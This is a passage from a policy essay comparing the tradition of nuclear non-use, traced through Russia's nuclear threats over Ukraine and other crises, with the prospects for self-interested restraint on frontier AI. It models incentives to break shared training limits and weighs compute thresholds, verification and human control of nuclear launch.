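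In September the war turned against Russia. Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv in the north-east and closed in on the Russian-held city of Kherson in the south. On 21 September Putin said that if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, "we will certainly make use of all weapon systems available to us", and added that he was not bluffing. Russia then announced that it was annexing the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to protect them by every available means.

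American intelligence agencies secretly told President Biden that the chance of Russian nuclear use was up to 50 percent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea came into doubt. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment takes this figure from the journalist Bob Woodward in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026). Matthew Bunn of Harvard also reports 50 percent if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026). Kühn's *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis* (2026) gives the assessment as "fifty percent or higher".

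The estimate applied only if Ukrainian troops threatened Crimea, so the risk also depended on how likely that was. If analysts had put that chance at one in five, the risk by that route would have been about 10 percent. In November Russian troops withdrew from Kherson across the Dnipro River, and the Ukrainian advance stopped there, so we don't know what Putin would have done if it had continued.

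American officials warned Russia through several channels. *The new nuclear terror* (Stallard, 2026) recounts that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, publicly threatened "catastrophic consequences", and that the CIA director, William Burns, carried the same message to his Russian counterpart in Ankara. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, spoke twice to his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, and told him that if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider all the restraints it had observed in Ukraine. Shoigu replied that he did not take kindly to threats.

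Putin retreated on 27 October, saying that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and that he had only hinted at them in reply to Western leaders.

### What China and India said

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Putin at a summit in Uzbekistan that "this is not the era of war", according to Firstpost's *India persuaded Russia to avert nuclear strike against Ukraine*. In early November, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on the world to "jointly oppose" the use of nuclear weapons or threats to use them, according to The Daily Beast's *Why Hasn’t Putin Used Nuclear Weapons?*. He did so in a meeting with the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, 19FortyFive reports. Later that month, leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible".

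Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, later said that Washington had urged China and India to engage Putin, "and I think successfully". We Are The Mighty's *India and China may have prevented a nuclear attack on Ukraine* presents this as a statement that Russia would otherwise have used nuclear weapons, but the quoted words don't support that. Blinken also had reason to speak well of his own diplomacy.

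The timing of the public statements makes it unlikely that they changed Putin's mind. Modi spoke on 16 September, five days before Putin's most serious threat, and was talking about the war in general. Xi's words and the Bali declaration came after Putin had backed away. If China and India changed his mind in October, they did it in private. Austin's calls to Shoigu on 21 and 23 October fit the timing better, although Putin could have had other reasons to de-escalate that week.

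### Why Russia might have held back

Some of the best evidence for a reputational motive comes from Russians. Perkovich notes that Putin and his ally Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, have several times cited the international condemnation that nuclear use would bring. But they were speaking in public, where it is easy to sound responsible. Sergey Karaganov is a more persuasive witness because he wants Russia to use nuclear weapons against a NATO country, so he had no reason to invent obstacles. Podvig points out that even Karaganov admitted in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain its decision to the "World Majority", his term for the countries outside the West.

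China and India also had their own reasons to object. An analysis at Russia Matters argues that neither wants the war to turn nuclear, if only because of how other countries in their regions would respond. Their fear of the precedent and of weapons spreading near their borders gives them a reason to punish Russia, so using nuclear weapons could hurt Putin even if he doesn't care about the precedent himself.

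It is much less certain whether China and India would have punished Russia. *What a Russian Nuclear Escalation Would Mean for China and India*, by Scobell, Stephenson and Singh, described China as "noticeably silent" about Putin's early threats. *Putin's Doomsday Scenario*, a commentary written after the annexations, argued that the Kremlin knew Beijing would not use its economic leverage. Neither Xi nor Modi publicly named a penalty. But China and India were buying much of the oil that Europe no longer wanted, so Putin stood to lose a lot if he misjudged them.

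NATO's conventional forces posed a more direct danger. Western commentators thought NATO could devastate Russian troops in Ukraine without nuclear weapons, and Austin's warning implied something similar. If ordinary deterrence explains Russia's restraint, the war is poor evidence for a self-interested tradition. But Putin may have doubted that Biden would risk nuclear war by attacking Russian forces.

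Other analysts think a nuclear weapon would have done Russia little good. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, notes in *Russia’s grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons* (2026) that fallout from eastern Ukraine could drift into Russia and that Moscow would be bombing land it claims as its own. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center adds that soldiers on today's battlefield are too dispersed for the weapons to have much military value. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports* (2026) also quotes him as expecting extremely severe political consequences for breaking the taboo.

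This argument applies better to using nuclear weapons to destroy troops than to using them for shock. Putin might have used one weapon to frighten Ukraine and its backers into a ceasefire, and the number of soldiers it killed would hardly have mattered for that purpose. If the battlefield gain was likely to be small, the reputational explanation would also be as hard to judge as it is in most of the Cold War cases.

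The last possibility is that Putin never intended to use nuclear weapons. *A Russian Nuclear Strike on Ukraine Is Not a Threat* (The Moscow Times, October 2022) noted that no Russian official had suggested Ukraine as a target and that Russia had not taken the physical steps that would precede an attack. It expected Russia's rhetoric to change dramatically before any such steps. Perkovich dismisses most Russian threats but makes an exception for late September and early October 2022, based on Putin's words, Russia's losses and American interceptions of Russian military communications. He concedes that officials have not described the intelligence, and he has heard only vague hints that it included activity around short-range nuclear weapons. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* quotes Burns as saying in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" that Russia might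 use them. Podvig thinks nobody knows for certain whether Russia was considering doing so.

In *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, Kühn (2025) compared the main theories of non-use with Russia's behavior in the crisis. He concluded that, without verifiable evidence, all of them could explain that behavior to some degree, but that nuclear deterrence and an international taboo stood out.

### What would tell the explanations apart

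Each explanation implies different documents in Moscow, Beijing and Washington.

| Explanation | What the records should contain | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing China and India | Private warnings that named a penalty, and Russian officials discussing it before 27 October 2022 | General statements against nuclear use, and Putin's references to condemnation |
| Fear of a NATO conventional attack | Russian plans for surviving one, and alarm after Austin's calls | American warnings, then Putin's retreat within days |
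| Little battlefield value | Staff studies that found few useful targets, whatever other countries might do | Judgments by outside analysts |
| No real intent | No warheads moved and no orders drafted | Russian messages that worried American intelligence and remain secret |

The American intercepts could settle the question of intent, and a future administration might release them. Answering the other questions would require Russian or Chinese files, which may stay closed for decades. Even with good minutes, historians would face the same difficulty they have with Truman and Eisenhower.

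After the annexations, Russia issued an official statement that its nuclear doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation", and two years later it rewrote the doctrine. A government that did not care what others thought would not have needed a legal case. Podvig infers that Russian leaders knew their justification was weak, because almost nobody, including their own supporters, had recognized the annexations. This is fairly good evidence that they expected to have to explain themselves, but only indirect evidence that having to do so would have stopped them from using nuclear weapons.

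### A wider doctrine and new threats

Under its 2014 military doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack, or to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. A 2020 policy document described further conditions, such as the detection of missiles heading for Russia, but kept the same high threshold. Podvig finds that none of its scenarios covered the war in Ukraine. Russia had started the war and could avoid defeat by withdrawing, so it could not plausibly claim that its survival was at stake.

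In November 2024 Russia lowered its stated threshold for nuclear use, reserving the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear state as a joint attack by both, a description that Russian officials can apply to Ukraine. The new wording makes nuclear use easier to justify at home, but it is unlikely to persuade governments that still regard the annexed regions as Ukrainian.

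Russia has kept making threats when the war goes badly, a pattern that Matlé and Rácz (2026) trace through May 2026 in *Russia’s Nuclear Signaling in 2026 and Implications for European Security*. On 9 May the risk of drone strikes forced Moscow to hold its Victory Day parade without military vehicles, and on 12 May Russia tested an intercontinental missile. On 17 May hundreds of Ukrainian drones attacked the capital, and on 19 May Russia began a sudden nuclear exercise with 64,000 soldiers, 140 aircraft and 13 submarines. Preparations for the missile test had been visible since March, so the timing was partly coincidence, but the Kremlin exploited it. Matlé and Rácz thought an actual attack unlikely, partly because Russia had not pulled its troops back from the front.

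In July Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that China had responded to talk of a nuclear strike with something close to an ultimatum. He had heard this from European leaders at a NATO summit, according to a Politico report relayed by Moldova Suverană's *China i-a dat un ultimatum lui Putin privind folosirea armelor nucleare*. Finnish President Alexander Stubb also said that Beijing was ready to influence Russia, but RBC-Ukraine's *У Китаї відповіли, чи давали гарантії щодо ядерного стримування РФ* (2026) reports that China did not confirm this. If an ultimatum exists, it would be the best evidence yet for the reputational explanation, but so far it is a secondhand account from a leader who gains if people believe it. Putin gave a different reason for restraint, saying that Ukrainian attacks did not do enough damage to justify a nuclear response.

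By late August, sources close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that more Russian officials thought Putin might at some point consider tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort, though there was no sign of preparations. On 1 October Putin said it was essential that nobody ever use weapons of mass destruction (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk*, 2026). He said that a gun hanging on the wall will fire, and that people should keep that in mind and avoid it (RIA Novosti, *Путин призвал избегать применения ядерного оружия*, 2026). The same day, he warned the West not to threaten Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, which Moscow says it would defend with nuclear weapons if necessary. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) concludes that he does not want a nuclear war and raises the threat to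 bully and coerce.

### Do empty threats weaken the tradition?

The number of nuclear threats Russia has made depends on what counts as a threat. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich accepts only one as a threat that materially changed the risk of nuclear war. He classes most of the others as allusions, which mention Russia's arsenal without a specific threat to use it, or as gestures, such as exercises that Russia wants its enemies to see. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025) describes a larger project that coded more than 400 statements and actions by both sides. The project found that most Russian signals served to make nuclear war seem uncontrollable and likely, but stopped short of explicit threats.

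Threats like these worked for a while. Russian intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid, according to *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine*, and IAI's *Securing Ukraine after the War* (2026) finds that it helped to restrict the scope and pace of early deliveries. Other governments have presumably noticed, and a state that can gain something just by mentioning its arsenal has a reason to try it.

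Russia has since gained less from its nuclear threats. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that by late October 2025 the threats had backfired and looked hollow. Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn write in Nowa Europa Wschodnia that Ukraine has consistently crossed the Kremlin's red lines. The failure of these threats helps the tradition of non-use in one respect, because a weapon that wins no concessions is less attractive to own and threaten with.

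It also creates two dangers. First, people who have heard many empty threats may miss a real one. An official who treated all 135 alike would have put the chance that any one of them was urgent at less than 1 percent, and would have dismissed the threat of September 2022 along with the rest. Second, a government whose words no longer frighten anyone may decide to take more frightening action. Karaganov argues for a nuclear strike on a NATO country because he thinks it would restore a fear that people have lost.

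Constant talk of nuclear use may also make it seem more ordinary inside Russia. In June 2026 a member of the St. Petersburg legislature, Viktor Perov, urged his colleagues to ask Putin to attack Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The 2024 doctrine gives people like him an official text to cite.

However, Russia has not used a nuclear weapon despite heavy losses in more than four years of war. If this case gets the same weight as each of Paul's ten wars, it lowers the estimated chance of use at the next temptation only from 1/12 to 1/13. Ukraine deserves more weight than an average case because Putin had more to gain than most leaders who abstained, but it counts as a refusal only if he was tempted.

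Podvig goes further, concluding that Russia's rhetoric and the reaction to it showed nuclear weapons to be "essentially unusable". The reaction did show that a nuclear state faces diplomatic penalties for threats alone, and that countries friendly to Russia will help impose them. But the Ukrainian army never reached the point at which American analysts most feared a launch, so the evidence supports a narrower claim, that nuclear weapons are hard to use for keeping conquered land that nobody else recognizes as the conqueror's.

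### India and Pakistan, Iran, and the end of New START

India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 with aircraft, missiles and drones. Bunn calls it the first large-scale combat of this kind between nuclear-armed states, and says it included the deepest strikes in 50 years. President Trump said afterwards that the United States had stopped "a nuclear conflict". Perkovich, however, cites studies by Pakistani and Indian analysts who concluded that neither side made a nuclear threat or believed that the other had made one. He also finds no credible nuclear threat by either country's top leaders in the Kargil War of 1999 or in five later crises. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint well enough, since each country could have destroyed the other's cities.

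In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Trump made his threat against Iranian civilization in April and ruled out a nuclear attack later that month. We can't tell from either statement whether his advisers ever drew up a nuclear option. The war is a much easier test of nuclear restraint than Ukraine, because the United States had such an advantage in conventional weapons that it had little to gain from using nuclear weapons.

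Bunn guesses that Iran is now more likely to have nuclear weapons in ten years, because it needs something to deter another attack. It still has enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. If conventional bombing alone can push a country toward nuclear weapons, a government weighing nuclear use should count only the additional proliferation that nuclear use would cause, which may be less than it seems.

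New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Amy Woolf argues in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026) that informal norms, including the norm of non-use, will have to play a larger part in managing the competition. The treaty never covered the short-range weapons that Russia might have used in Ukraine, so its end does not directly make such an attack easier, but it does leave the two countries with less reason to talk.

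Woolf suggests that the nuclear states begin by reissuing their past statements on the dangers of nuclear competition. This would be easy, and would give other governments words to hold them to, as the Bali declaration did. In January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine, Russia joined the other four permanent members of the Security Council in such a statement, which declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

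## What would have to be true for the same logic to restrain frontier AI?

A state or company would keep a shared limit on frontier AI out of self-interest only if it expected to keep needing its rivals' restraint. Nuclear states have generally expected this, because attacking a country without nuclear weapons would not have ended their rivalry with other nuclear powers. Some people think a large enough lead in AI could end such a rivalry for good, and a developer that believes this has little reason to care what example it sets.

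### Building and using

The tradition of non-use did not stop states from building nuclear weapons. Nine built them, and the United States and the Soviet Union planned in detail how to use short-range ones if a conventional war went badly, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* recounts. A limit on AI capabilities would require a kind of restraint that these states refused.

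A tradition of restraint in AI would also require giving up more. When Eisenhower left the bomb unused in Korea, he still had it and could have changed his mind. A developer that keeps to a limit on training doesn't get the more capable model, and may need months to catch up if a rival breaks the limit.

Governments once discussed limits on building nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed putting dangerous nuclear work everywhere under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that any one of several obstacles could have sunk the plan. It would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep making bombs through most of the process. Stalin had already committed himself to a Soviet bomb and did not want foreign inspectors.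 In Washington, many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, called the industrial contrast between the two countries an "oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

The leader had little interest in trading away an advantage it expected to last, and the laggard would not accept a freeze that preserved that advantage. Both obstacles could recur in AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by contrasting the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

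The line between having and using is also less clear in AI. A warhead in a silo does nothing until somebody launches it, but a company can start using a new model as soon as training ends, including to help develop the next one. Even the training may be risky. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, counts it as a danger in itself, because nobody yet knows what properties the stronger model will have.

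The closest AI counterpart to nuclear non-use is a company's decision not to release a dangerous model it has finished. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who make such decisions, with an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. But unlike a launch, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm when other people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a capability.

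### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Critics also reject the comparison for reasons beyond the distinction between building and using. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful in most of the economy, and that it has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium for governments to control. The article concedes that a few firms dominate the making of advanced chips, but it predicts that others will catch up and cites large-scale chip smuggling into China. It also argues that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually.

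Zaidi and Dafoe, who think the comparison is instructive, list many of the same differences. They add that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. Private companies lead AI development, and AI's accident risks are harder to picture than a destroyed city.

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a division between people who think the nuclear comparison helps us understand strategic competition and people who think it distracts from what is new about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and found that most of its value does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. It provides concepts for analyzing rivalry and examples of failed approaches to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example,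 scholars can learn about AI by explaining why an international AI inspectorate could not copy the nuclear one.

The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends its reliance on nuclear arms control partly by arguing that people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence. That makes the comparison useful for teaching, but not more accurate. An essay on Verfassungsblog argues more modestly that restraint on advanced AI will be hard, but that legal scholars should study when it is viable.

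Most of the works in Hatz's review concern institutions, strategy or treaties, but the tradition of nuclear non-use survived without a treaty banning use. The closest they come to discussing such a tradition is an argument Hatz attributes to Matthijs Maas, among others, that norms, openness and communities of experts can help where governments cannot verify compliance. Most of what the tradition implies for AI therefore has to be inferred from how it worked.

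### Six conditions

| Condition | How nuclear use has met it |
|---|---|
| A bright line | Any nuclear explosion in war crosses it, whatever its size |
| Breaches that others can see | Nobody could hide a nuclear attack for long |
| A gain small enough to forgo | Conventional weapons could usually do much of the job |
| Costs that fall on the breaker | Allies, trading partners and enemies would know whom to blame |
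| A future in which others can impose those costs | The user would still need the same allies and face the same rivals |
| An existing record of abstention | More than eighty years |

The record of abstention is probably the least necessary condition. Eisenhower already worried about his allies in 1953, when the record was less than eight years old. The other conditions can partly make up for one another, since a government that gains almost nothing from an act may refrain even if nobody could catch it.

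### The inequality for a shared limit

Suppose several states or companies have an understanding that none of them will train models beyond some limit. A purely self-interested member would break it if

G > m × [R + A + q·v/(1 − d·k)]

G is what an actor gains by breaking the limit rather than doing its best within it, minus any added risk of an accident that harms the actor itself, and m is the chance that the others find out. R is the loss of standing, and A is the loss of partners, such as allied governments, chip suppliers or customers.

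The last term is the precedent cost. In the nuclear version it was the added risk of suffering a nuclear attack, and here it is the loss of the others' restraint. A year of that restraint is worth v to the breaker, and q is the chance that the others, on finding out, abandon a limit they would otherwise have kept. As before, d is the weight the breaker gives next year's losses compared with this year's. The new factor, k, is the chance each year that the breaker will still need the others' restraint a year later. The spread of advanced AI to more developers has no separate term because it is one way the others' restraint could end.

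Two kinds of developer have no reason to worry about the precedent they would set by breaking a limit. The first doesn't fear a race, because it thinks the technology is safe or that it is far ahead, so it puts no value on the others' restraint and v is zero. The second believes the others are already cheating, so it thinks there is no restraint left to lose and q is zero. A false rumor of cheating could therefore end a limit that everyone was keeping.

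As an illustration, let R and A add up to 20, and let v be 10, q 0.8 and d 0.9.

| The breaker's expectations | m | k | Gain above which a breach pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others will certainly find out, and it will always need their restraint | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Others will certainly find out, but it will probably not need their restraint for long | 1 | 0.4 | 32.5 |
| Others will probably not find out, and it will always need their restraint | 0.3 | 1 | 30 |
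| Others will probably not find out, and it will probably not need their restraint for long | 0.3 | 0.4 | About 10 |

A gain worth 40 would tempt every developer in the table except the first. The table's figures also depend on other developers reacting at once. If they took two years to find out, the precedent cost would fall from 80 to about 65 for a developer that will always need their restraint, but from 12.5 to less than 2 for one with k = 0.4.

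### A lead that ends the rivalry

The most serious obstacle to self-interested restraint is the belief that the first country to break the limit would win the race outright. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this as a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one country get its way in every field indefinitely, and asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. A reputation for keeping promises would normally help, because other governments can punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have little to fear from them.

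The inequality counts years only up to the one in which the breaker expects to win. If it expects to win within a year, k is zero and the precedent cost falls from 80 to 8. R and A would shrink too, because allies and customers have trouble punishing a state they cannot do without. If the breaker sees even a 20 percent chance each year that it will no longer need the others' restraint, the gain required for a breach falls from 100 to about 49. The prospect of winning also makes G much larger.

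Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible. Among other things, a country would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear, which would be extremely difficult against a nuclear power. They also think the damage to its reputation would still matter somewhat, because a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant. But a leader's restraint depends on what the leader believes, even if the belief is mistaken. American officials in 1946 were wrong about how long their nuclear monopoly would last, and the error made them less willing to give it up.

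Patell and Guest warn that rivals who share the belief could be tempted into preventive war. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power's ability to sabotage the others' AI projects deters them from a bid for dominance. Such threats could restrain a developer that expected to win, because rivals could sabotage its project before it won. That would be deterrence rather than self-deterrence, and it would work only if rivals noticed the project in time.

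### Why breaking an AI limit could be tempting

A more capable AI model can earn money, speed up research and serve an army, so G includes commercial gains that a nuclear attack does not offer. But a limit on training would leave everyone with the models they already had. If AI's value rises by degrees, as AI Frontiers argues, the next model may be only somewhat better than the last, and a single breach would bring a smaller gain than the enthusiasm for AI suggests. However, the temptation to breach the limit would return with every new model.

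Developers could also break a limit in secret. Patell and Guest note that to be sure no undisclosed model exists, other countries might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole United States, in case there is a hidden data center. Gan's results suggest that much weaker monitoring could deter cheating. In an illustrative example, a country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, the two are back in an open race. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or roughly 2.5. That is less reassuring for a country that wants to be safe, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

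If a private company broke a limit, foreign governments might retaliate against its country while the company kept the profit. They may see a company's work as its country's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. The company's own government could penalize it through fines or licensing, but might prefer not to if it wanted to stay ahead. A company that is falling behind, like a regime losing a war, may not exist in a few years, so it has less reason to worry about the precedent.

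A government that broke a limit on AI might lose little standing, because AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that countries want to limit a weapon when its horror seems to outweigh its military value, but training a large model looks like any other work in a data center. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that future technologies may cause no visible harm before governments have to decide on limits. People might come to regard a dangerous training run with horror, but self-interested governments would not create that feeling on their own, just as they did not create the horror of the bomb.

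Rapid change may be the biggest obstacle, because it could make restraint on AI weaken with time. The nuclear tradition probably grew stronger as armies built the conventional forces to fight without the bomb. In Gan's model, a pause in AI development gets harder to keep the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader has less time to notice and respond, so the two sides need more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the burden of monitoring exceeds what either side gains from cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

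If both countries also matched their safety research and verified it, the pause could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost would rule out the agreement from the start. These figures depend on invented national payoffs, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its exact size. Still, these pauses would be far shorter than the one in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for an American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. A limit that also froze the number of chips should slow the loss of warning time, but at a much higher economic cost.

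### If rivals can catch up

The case for restraint is strongest if no lead lasts. A developer that broke the limit would then have a few months' advantage before facing rivals who had dropped their own restraint, in a race that it also feared. Using the numbers above, a six-month lead worth 5 a month would gain it 30. That is well short of the 100 it would need to make breaking the limit worthwhile if it expected discovery and a continuing rivalry.

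Some evidence suggests that leads are short. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the American bomb project, thinks key AI ideas would leak even from laboratories with wartime security, leaving rival teams close behind. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurement. It also implies that a leader can pause briefly without losing its lead, because fewer ideas spread to the follower as it catches up.

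Developers may also fear the race itself. In Gan's example, the probability of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 27 percent if both first pause for a year and continue their safety research. Gan takes the underlying risk from an AI Futures Project scenario and does not present it as an estimate. Unlike the damage from a nuclear attack on another country, the damage from a loss of control over AI would fall on the developer's own country, so fear of it reduces G directly, even if no other government objects or copies the act.

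Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how strong that fear would have to be. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the state that gets there first has raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. The results depend on how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe victory is, and on how much the other side's victory harms the loser.

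By their formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest would each keep pausing as long as the other did, provided catastrophe were at least 1.6 times as bad as safe victory is good. Each would pause even while the other raced only if catastrophe were about 9 times as bad. Between 1.6 and 9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the rivals trust each other. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

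This argument for restraint does not rely on a tradition, because the game has no later round in which anyone could punish or copy a breach. It assumes that states fear catastrophe, which they may not. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes as signs that this fear is growing, but they think the room for a moratorium is still limited.

Closely matched rivals would find a lead less valuable, but they would also find cheating harder to stop. Gan calculates that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the gap were large, the weaker side would see a mutual pause as a chance to overtake the stronger one. In Roussel and colleagues' winner-takes-all contest, a side with a 73 percent chance of winning would keep the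 pause if catastrophe were at least 0.4 times as bad as victory is good, but the laggard would keep it only if catastrophe were at least 2.8 times as bad.

Much of this disagreement depends on what a country can gain from a temporary lead. Gan assumes that a country which secretly overtakes a paused rival gains something lasting, perhaps by using its advantage before the rival recovers. If it only mattered who first built AI that outperforms human experts in every field, the follower in Gan's example would gain nothing, because the leader would restart on schedule after three years and still get there first. A government that thinks a few months of superiority could let a rival disable its defenses will see a secret breach as a threat to its survival, while one that doubts this has much less to lose by waiting.

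### Four candidate lines

| Line | Clarity | Can others see a breach? | What abstainers give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Exact, but the number is arbitrary | Partly | A more capable model |
| AI that improves itself without human direction | Clear in principle, blurred in practice | Hardly at all | Possibly the fastest route to a lead |
| Release of a model that fails safety tests | Only as clear as the tests | Release yes, test results not always | Revenue until the model passes |
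| AI control of nuclear launch | Fairly clear | Not unless the state reveals it | Very little |

A compute threshold caps the computation used to train a model. It is easy to state, but it has the weakness that Schelling found in limits on the size of bombs, because no particular number stands out. Developers also learn to train better models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold would allow more capable models each year. Governments would have to keep lowering it and renegotiate the agreement each time.

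Outsiders can see large data centers and their power supplies, but they can't see what the chips are calculating. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold and let a joint body check the records. This would warn each side of the other's large runs without capping what either could build, which is easier to accept than a ban. He argues that improvements in inspection and analysis could undermine each other, because closer inspection gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, and better tools for analyzing the records strengthen both effects.

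Daley draws a warning from the 1963 test-ban talks. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The resulting treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, where compliance was hardest to check. An AI agreement might likewise cover the largest data centers and leave out the smaller or dispersed runs that a cheater would prefer. Daley also says verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and a leader who expects a lasting monopoly would have no reason to join.

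A ban on AI that improves itself without human direction fits the nuclear model badly, though it would address one of the developments people fear most. Patell and Guest note that AI systems already help to develop their successors. Human direction could fade gradually, as engineers go from designing every experiment to approving a list of them each morning. No single event would mark the point where human direction ended, and the change would happen inside a company's own computers. The company might also expect its largest gains from reaching that point first.

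The release of a model is a public event. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, other people can copy them and nobody can recall them, so the release is about as visible and final as an explosion. Everyone also knows which company did it, and its customers and government could punish it. But a company that chose its own tests could pass nearly any model, so a line against releasing models that fail would need common tests and an outside examiner. The line also would not cover a dangerous model that the company kept for its own use.

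Keeping AI from controlling nuclear launch is the most promising of the four. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on AI elsewhere. A state would gain little by handing the decision to AI, perhaps a few minutes in a crisis, while a mistaken launch would bring retaliation. Other governments could not easily inspect its command system, but a state that automated its launches to deter an attack would have to tell its rivals for the deterrent to work.

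The line is blurry, because AI that filters warning data and recommends a response could leave a president with little real choice. Governments could observe the line without slowing the training of any model. But each would be forgoing a use of AI because it feared the result, which is how the nuclear tradition began.

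## Is a record of restraint forming in AI, and does breaking it cost anything?

A record of restraint has begun to form in AI, but it consists mostly of statements that required little sacrifice and pauses that lasted weeks. Companies that broke or weakened safety promises have lost some staff and some goodwill. Customers and investors have treated a company that held back at least as harshly.

### What governments have put on record

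Human control of nuclear weapons has the longest official record of any limit on AI. The United States, Britain and France each committed to it in 2022. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point, so a later Chinese government could not easily claim that the United States had made it up.

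The sentence affirms a need but contains no promise, definition of control or provision for inspection. Neither government was known to want AI to make this decision, so neither is known to have given anything up. If a tradition is tested only when a government is tempted to break it, the two years since then have added little to the record. Other governments can still quote the statement if either country automates its launches.

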